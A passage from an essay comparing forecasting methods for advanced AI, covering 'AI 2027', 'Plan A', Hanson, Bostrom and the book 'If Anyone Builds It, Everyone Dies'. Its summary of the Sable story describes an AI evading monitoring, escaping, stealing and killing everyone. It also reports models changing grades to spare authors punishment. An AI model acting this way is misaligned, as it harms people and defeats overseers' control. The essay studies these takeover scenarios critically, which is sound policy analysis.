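| Retrain workers whom AGI replaces | Jobs that AGI can't soon do as well | A bad analogy with earlier automation |
| Beat China to AGI | How the winner uses its lead before China catches up | Nobody has thought about the next step |
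| Agree on safety rules with other countries | What each country would gain by cheating | An unexplained assumption that people will ignore their incentives |
| Make developers liable for harm | Why a company two months ahead of its rival would slow down | It may miss the main problem |

The group also found an inconsistency in its own work. It wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that a strong agreement would need ways to check each side's compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. It therefore added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology. This made the story more consistent and, more usefully, changed what the group recommended for the present.

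The liability example is less convincing. AI Futures Project tests liability in the world of *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from a race and an AI with the wrong goals. Someone more worried about criminals using AI could write another scenario, in which courts still work and the threat of damages makes a company more careful. The group accepts this, and agrees that liability could be a modest improvement within a larger package. It suggests that supporters of such a policy find a scenario in which it matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how far it departs from what they usually expect.

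One reader objected that the question about incentives assumes governments act rationally, and gave President Trump's tariffs as a counterexample. The group replied in a footnote that people may act against their interests as long as the author explains why. This keeps the question useful, though an author can explain almost any convenient decision as a whim.

AI Futures Project admits that the method has drawbacks. Readers can't tell from a story which parts its authors are sure of, or which parts the conclusion depends on, so they may argue about trivia. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy minister. Authors can become more confident after writing a story while still confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one future. Its remedy is to write several scenarios and favour policies that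 would work in many of them. This is similar to robust decision making, but with far fewer futures.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Almost any plan works in some plausible story, so one success is little evidence of how often the plan would work. Repeated failure to write such a story is much stronger evidence against a plan.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The group put its own recommendations through this test in a scenario it published in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, describe Plan A as what they think should happen, and as plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo set out four principles behind it in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

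- Buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself.
- Make AI companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though not their customers' conversations.
- Spread AI widely, by letting other companies and countries catch up.
- Keep the process reversible, by destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses.

The last principle deals with a problem the first three create. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so a race that restarted years later could use ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the original. Destroying the new data centres would return the countries to roughly where they started.

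The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous AI.

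That estimate also limits how long the slowdown can safely last. Arms treaties tend to break down, and better chips and methods would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. So in the story, the countries continue to improve AI until the mid-2030s, when it matches top human experts. They then stop, keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. In 2040 they give AI the final say over things such as nuclear weapons, and soon afterwards it becomes superintelligent. Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a public dividend from an economy that has been roughly doubling every year.

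Plan A rests on several assumptions, most of which are stated in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Its introduction says that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, that the leader of the race will have only a small lead and won't slow down alone, and that people will lose control of AI if the race continues. It adds that even if the AI does what its makers want, a few people could end up ruling the world. Someone who expects superintelligence to take fifty years should reject Plan A, because its drawbacks would come long before its benefits.

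The AI Futures Project wrote *Plan A* as a story partly to find its own mistakes, and partly because it thinks other proposals avoid the hard choices. Larsen (2026) complains that nobody has worked through a rival plan in comparable depth, which makes contradictions hard to find. The group compares its work to military planning for a war over Taiwan, and hopes critics will judge it against the best existing plans rather than an imagined one that requires no hard choices.

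### Forecast or recommendation?

AI Futures Project says it recommends carrying out Plan A and predicts the effects that follow. In his essay "Selective Optimism", Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped the group improve its drafts, calls the result an optimistic forecast, which he considers neither a recommendation nor a prediction. He complains that readers can't tell which events the group wants and which it included for realism. For example, the group might think a handover to AI in 2040 is ideal, or only the best that politics will allow.

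Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and says the authors would too. That supports Ngo's complaint, since many readers will take the date in the title as the recommended one. Ngo had advised removing the dates, and thezvi answers that people would then have mocked the authors. That may be true, but the authors could have kept the dates in the story and chosen another title.

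Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopes in the plan from the predictions. Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, made a similar complaint. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group says it wishes it had separated the two better, but calls the difficulty inherent in the format. Few readers will open the supplement, so the group could have reduced the problem by marking each major event in the text as a hope, a prediction or an invention.

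Ngo's objection to the politics is more important. He expects AI to cause so much conflict within the United States and China that both governments become cautious, and he worries that treating a race between them as inevitable could help cause one. Larsen replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a plan has to start from that view. Kokotajlo later moved partway towards Ngo's position. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, recorded less than three weeks after publication, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He reasoned that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Publishing a detailed plan should lead to revisions like this one, which would change the order of the story's central events.

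### A wise America

Semafor wrote that Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leaders. Alexander says this is partly deliberate. In the story, America makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to cheat when it would benefit. Assuming that America chooses well is reasonable, within limits, for a recommendation, because advice only helps those who take it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

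But Plan A depends on America continuing to choose well for eleven years, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Relaxing that assumption would be the most useful further test. A reader commenting on the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues suggested a scenario in which voters who dislike AI companies elect a president who takes the companies over. Another scenario could show a later president using the inspection system against opponents.

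Krier fears something like the second. He argues that the plan gives governments dangerous tools, such as taps on data-centre networks and the means to shut down 90 per cent of the computing power used for training. The authors reply that the American government can already look inside data centres and take control of companies under existing law, and that the taps would let foreign governments and the public see what it sees. Their point about visibility is good, but a president with the legal power to interfere with a company still has to find a way to do it, and equipment already installed in every data centre would make that much quicker.

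Krier also thinks such a detailed plan leaves too little room for trial and error. The authors answer that it provides ten extra years for that. They are right about the time, but some of their choices would be hard to undo. Publishing a method is harder to reverse than building a data centre, because a government can't make researchers forget what they have read. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that open research could reveal a method efficient enough to make modest computers dangerous, which would defeat any control over chips. The reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If both are true, the plan's success depends on how much computing power a superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

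### How good would the plan have to be?

In *Superintelligence soon*, the policy commentator Pethokoukis (2026) proposes that one plainly absurd key premise should discredit a whole scenario, much as a court may disregard a witness caught in one lie. He finds the scenario's economics unconvincing. His rule is fair if the plan depends on the premise. thezvi also thinks the growth figures are too optimistic, but argues that the plan would still make sense if the economic effects were much smaller. That seems right for the parts of the plan about inspecting chips and publishing research, but not for paying a generous income to everyone who has lost a job.

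Other readers thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at between 5 and 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does happen. He also thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn against people. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the plan is 55 per cent. A campaign that raised the plan's chance of happening from 10 to 15 per cent would then reduce the overall danger by

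0.05 × (0.55 − 0.15) = 0.02,

or two percentage points. An improbable plan can therefore be well worth promoting, as the authors claim.

The calculation makes the plan look better than it should in two ways. A world in which two rival governments manage such a deal is probably more competent than ours, and would face less danger under any plan. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts. If a campaign produced a weak treaty that collapsed in 2034 with the new data centres still standing, the race would restart with far more computing power. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls this problem "dry tinder". Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says that the plan is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, and that strong verification and transparency would achieve a lot without the rest of the plan. The scenario can't establish this, because the deal in it holds.

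The comparison with rival plans is uneven too. AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals, in Plan C the leading developer uses up its lead working on safety, in Plan D the race continues, and in Plan S the world shuts down advanced AI development. Kokotajlo told commenters that he wrote the stories for plans such as B and S in less detail and left their endings open. There, AI Futures Project also concedes that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Nate Soares, who prefers Plan S, calls Plan A the best concrete picture of a good future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. As the earlier experiments on detail suggest, readers may find Plan A more believable than a rival simply because they have read more about it. For a fair comparison, supporters of Plan S would need to write a scenario of similar length.

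### Triggers

Sarma and colleagues take a less ambitious approach that doesn't require governments to agree on one story. They advise officials to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for a single date, and to prepare for hard cases, since tools built for those are often useful in easier ones. They then advise officials to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

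Different policies should be timed differently. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to what AI can do, especially whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders. They think help for workers can wait for evidence of job losses, while investment in innovation should continue regardless of forecast dates. They also want forecasters to estimate how a decision would change the outcome, which a single probability doesn't show.

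The regret table shows why triggers are attractive. Suppose the government starts with Plan A and switches to Plan C when it sees signs of fast progress. Preparing for the switch uses some resources, so this combined plan scores 9 under slow progress and 6 under both continued and fast progress. Its largest regret is 2, compared with 4 for Plan B, and its expected score with the earlier probabilities is 8.1, almost as high as Plan A's. But if the government notices the signs too late and the plan scores only 2 under fast progress, the plan's largest regret rises to 6, above Plan B's.

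A trigger therefore has to leave enough time to act. If AI can complete projects that take a person one week, and this length doubles every four months, it will reach three weeks in a little over six months. Alexander estimates that the technology for inspecting data centres would take one or two years to develop, so a government that waited until the one-week mark to fund it would not have it ready for a deal at the three-week mark. The second trigger could come even later in practice, because AI companies know best how much of their research AI is doing and may not want to tell anyone. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies start measuring AI's share of their research in a standard way now, and suggest that governments may have to arrange for them to share the results.

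## Choosing between a scenario and an argument

The AI Futures Project recommended Plan A by telling a story, but it could have defended much the same plan with premises and a conclusion. The two forms are easiest to compare when writers have used both on the same subject.

### Two books about machine minds

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hanson's *The Age of Em* are both about a world in which machines can do whatever human minds can. Bostrom concludes that people could permanently lose control of the future, whatever kind of machine is built. He can't say what the machines' labour would cost or where they would live, because that depends on the kind of machine. Hanson answers both questions by assuming from the start that the machines are emulations of human brains.

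Hanson's choice also lets him use ordinary social science. Caplan, writing for Econlib, notes that Hanson often argues by analogy that ems will usually do what people usually do in the same situation, because ems are copies of people. Another Econlib article discusses Thomas Malthus's model, in which population grows until wages fall to the bare minimum needed to live. It calls the model a colossal failure for human beings, but says it works once people can copy minds like software.

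The drawback of a scenario like *The Age of Em* is that it covers only a short period. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) calls the book too conservative to deal with later eras, when stranger minds may dominate the world. Bostrom's argument covers those eras, which could last far longer than the year or two that Hanson gives the ems.

Comparing the two books also reveals an assumption in each. Bostrom's second premise requires a single mind to have a decisive lead, which no mind has in Hanson's world because many employers compete. Hanson has to assume that no group of ems breaks away and takes over.

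*Superintelligence* would be irrelevant if people could never build a mind far better than their own. If another of Bostrom's premises were false, his conclusion would fail or apply to fewer futures, but the book would still be about a technology that could arrive. It is much easier to imagine what would make *The Age of Em* irrelevant, which is engineers building human-level AI in some other way before they could copy a brain. Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that ordinary software reaches human level first, a 5 per cent chance that brain emulation does, and a 10 per cent chance that neither ever will. Hanson's premise then holds in 5 per cent of futures, while Bostrom's could hold in up to 90 per cent.

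Bayesian Investor is least sure of Hanson's assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it requires complex systems. Even if Hanson is right about this, he could be wrong about ems, because developers can train capable models without understanding how they work.

Singularity Weblog's *The Age of Em* reports that Hanson put the chance of his scenario at 1 in 1,000. Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes him asking why there are far more historians than futurists when people can influence only the future. That is a good reason to study the future, but a weak reason to study such an unlikely scenario. The best reason to read Hanson's book now is that parts of it, such as the argument about wages, don't depend on ems.

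A government that wants to know whether AI could be dangerous enough to regulate should start with an argument like Bostrom's. A labour ministry that already expects AI to replace workers needs a scenario like Hanson's, but built on a more likely premise.

### A story inside an argument

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use both an argument and a scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Part I, they argue that training gives AI strange goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone. In Part II, they tell a story in which this happens, and in Part III they call for an international treaty banning further AI progress.

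In the story, a company called Galvanic lets its new model, Sable, work on hard mathematics problems overnight, using all the company's chips. Sable's thoughts drift into a form that Galvanic's monitoring doesn't recognise, and it finds a way to pass on its aim of escaping to the version Galvanic sells. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and release a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. People give Sable enormous computing power to find cures. It eventually becomes superintelligent, and everyone dies.

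On their book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their story isn't a prediction and that any one path is unlikely, but that many paths can lead to the same outcome. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they add that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, and that the story illustrates how those arguments fit together. They think ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would be more convincing, but they didn't have room for them.

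A hundred stories that share an assumption are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI ever makes a sudden leap in ability, and every story includes one. The stories would then show, at most, what happens in that 40 per cent of futures. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch an opening without a leap, in which progress is gradual and people patch each problem as it appears, until one ordinary day AI systems become able to take over together. Writing that story in full would have answered their critics better, because many of them expect gradual progress.

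*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the story slows events down because a sudden jump to superintelligence would have felt less plausible to readers, though it could easily happen. It calls the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the strange future it predicts. If this is right, a reader who finds the story believable has learned very little about how likely the danger is.

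### Do the objections reach the argument?

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, objected mainly to "parallel scaling", the technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it uses more chips. He doubted that anything like it existed and found it suspiciously convenient, because it replaces a future in which many competing AIs improve over years with one in which a single AI becomes dangerous overnight. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a sudden change is likely, this is where they really disagree with more moderate people, and they should have defended it.

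Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to prefer its scenario, but Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* identifies the same gap in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because nobody would survive a failure. If AI improves gradually, however, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Collier thinks the claim needs a sharp break between those systems and the dangerous one, and she counts only two sentences about a fast takeoff, both in their introduction.

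*Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that experience with an AI too weak to take over the world isn't experience with one that could. In the discussion below it, Collier replied that even a superintelligence might not be strong enough, since engineering a virus, for instance, may take many slow laboratory experiments however clever the designer is. She withdrew her claim that the book depends on a full intelligence explosion, but still thought it needed a sharp break. A commenter disputed that, pointing out that Sable differs from earlier models by three technical advances, about as many as separate one generation of real models from the next.

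The commenter may be right about the size of the jump, but Collier's objection is also about how much the argument has to prove. She accepts that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. The book's title says that it *will* kill everyone. Her weaker claim can be true even if researchers learn something from earlier systems, while the title's claim requires everything they learn to be inadequate. Her objection therefore weakens the case for certain extinction, but the danger is still serious.

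*AI 2027* supports the same conclusion. Together, its two endings describe how a disaster could occur without an overnight leap in AI capabilities and how people's decisions could prevent it, though they aren't evidence of what will happen.

In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend making Sable the only AI of its strength in their story. They compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones and explodes if each produces 1.02. After 100 rounds, 1,000 neutrons become about 130 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. The comparison explains how a small lead could matter enormously, but only if AI has a similar threshold, which their critics doubt.

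Other objections apply only to the story. A reader in the *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread* imagined a sceptic saying that a tale about androids in a North Dakota barn is no argument that an AI could build them. That is true, but Part I doesn't depend on androids. For *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, 80,000 Hours retold the story in a 40-minute video that changed several details but kept the book's core arguments. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that some changes made Sable more like current AI, which doesn't reason in raw numbers as the original Sable does. A more demanding retelling would give Sable several equal rivals and remove the overnight leap.

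Changing Lanes' *Book Review* attacks a premise directly, arguing that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The republished review adds some evidence against that objection, from a test in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time when a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3 per cent of the time when a good grade would.

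Consequences outside the task changed the models' answers, which looks a little like wanting something. But the apparent goal was to spare someone punishment, which is a familiar human motive and unlike the alien goals that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Collier points out that developers train these models on text written by people, so human motives are unsurprising. More experiments like this one would test Part I better than any improvement to Sable's plot.

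### What two opposing groups agreed on

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" both came out in April 2025 and seemed to describe different worlds. The AI Futures Project called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". In September, the pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, included a section on why it was hard to find a middle ground.

People from both groups had already found some. In July, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that November.

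Much of the statement is about "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | Both groups | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | AI could beat the best people on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. | Some tests are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. | High scores don't mean that AI can easily do the job. |
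| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029. | Developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years. | It will probably take much longer. |
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029. | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade. | Nobody will build it in a laboratory, because it needs long experience of the real world. |
| Giving AI the right goals | Nobody has solved this, so people also need other defences. | It is vital for strong AGI, because other controls will fail. | It helps, and other controls will help manage the effects of AI. |
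| AI that automates AI research | Rapid gains in secret would be dangerous. | Ability will rise very quickly. | A lack of real-world data, among other things, could hold it back. |

The groups also agreed that current AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons or make government decisions, that independent auditors should test the most advanced systems, and that governments need more technical experts. These proposals don't depend on who is right about the 2030s, which makes them easier to defend than most AI policies.

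Some of the agreement comes from the definition of strong AGI. Both groups say that it would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but hardly anyone could call a machine that does virtually everything better than people normal. Their agreement on the forecasts about tests and flights is more informative because either group could have rejected them, though both could still be wrong.

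Part of this agreement had been hard to see because one work was a scenario and the other an argument. Readers often treated the dates in *AI 2027* as its authors' central forecast. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), for example, reported that the scenario predicted AI would be better than people at virtually every task within two years. But at publication, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint statement, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerned change over decades, so it gave readers few dated claims to compare with the scenario's.

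But form can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups had also argued directly, where neither had to tell a story. People in a debate naturally concentrate on where they differ most. The search for specific predictions about the next few years revealed the agreement. Anyone comparing a story with an argument could do the same by asking both authors what they expect by a given date.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens when AI can do AI research by itself. According to CSET's report on the workshop, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. A commenter on the joint statement asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The groups were already working on measures to tell their two futures apart. Narayanan and Kapoor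 had at least said that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade.

### Do stories persuade without evidence?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on vague theory, parables and a long story instead of the evidence readers would expect. The general worry is that a story seems true when each event follows naturally from the one before, and a skilled writer can achieve that with almost any events. Another author could start the story with the same company and chips and end it with a cure for cancer.

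Such stories can reach many people. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. It is less clear that they change minds. The reader who mentioned the barn already agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, doubted that the Sable story would persuade a sceptic, and asked whether anyone had evidence that it did.

The complaint is fair for Sable, and Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede it by resting their case on Part I. But cutting the story wouldn't have helped, because Part I has just as little evidence on how fast AI will improve. Economics and physics support many of Hanson's steps in *The Age of Em*, but that evidence doesn't support his premise, so the world he describes will probably never exist. *AI 2027* does best of the three because it included data and forecasts with the story, and readers could soon check its early chapters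 against events.

The usual reply is that a story exposes gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. The AI Futures Project turned this idea into "scenario scrutiny". The Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good example. A reader can accept Part I of the book without asking how AI gets from harmless to unstoppable, but Yudkowsky and Soares had to choose a way before they could write the story in Part II. They chose parallel scaling, and Alexander focused on that step.

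Reassuring arguments can also leave gaps that a scenario would expose. Narayanan and Kapoor say they give little attention to self-improving AI because they don't think it will lead to superintelligence. Anyone writing a scenario based on their view would have to decide what happens after a company announces that AI now does all its research. But scenarios can obscure things too. The dates in *AI 2027* misled readers about what its writers believed.

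*AI Survival Stories* combines scenarios with an argument in a way that other authors could copy. It starts from an argument whose two premises are that AI will keep improving until it is extremely powerful, and that it will then destroy humanity. It then classifies the stories in which humanity survives. At least one premise is false in each story, so a reader who thinks a particular story is likely can see which premise to doubt. A reader who gives a 30 per cent chance to AI never becoming extremely powerful, and a 60 per cent chance to humanity surviving if it does, has a probability of destruction of 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent.

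Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write their own detailed story, and say that optimistic stories tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Doubters should write one, because they would then have to say which of these they are assuming and why it is realistic. An author with room for both an argument and a scenario should state the argument first, then write one story in which its most doubtful premise is true and another in which that premise is false.

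### The four forms compared

*The Age of Em* doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it has as much detail as a path but isn't a story.

| | Broad classes | Scenario set | Detailed path | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Centuries to millions of years | Usually 5 to 30 years | Usually 2 to 15 years | As far as the premises hold |
| Scope | Nearly every future, but few features of each | A few contrasting futures | One future, perhaps with two endings | Every future in which the premises are true |
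| Detail | Very little | Moderate | Dates, quantities and named actors | Causes, but few dates or actors |
| Ease of giving a probability | Fairly easy to express if the classes don't overlap, but hard to justify | Hard for a whole scenario, easier for its main events | Easy for dated events, but tiny for the whole story | Possible for each premise, but small changes can alter the total greatly |
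| What would count against it | A future that fits no class, or several | An important development outside the set's range, or the failure of an assumption that every scenario shares | The failure of an essential assumption, or main events that don't happen | A false premise, or a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| Typical error | Treating the classes as equally likely | Leaving out an important combination | Making a guess look like a finding | Relying on a premise that nobody has stated |

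A reader can judge any of these works by asking:

- Is the author predicting, exploring, testing a plan or recommending one?
- Which assumption would change the conclusion most if it were false, and what is the evidence for it?
- Which details come from data, and which did the author invent?
- Does the conclusion survive if someone rewrites the least convincing step?
- What probability and median date does the author give, if any?
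- Which futures did the author leave out, and why?
- What could happen in the next two years that would make the author less confident?
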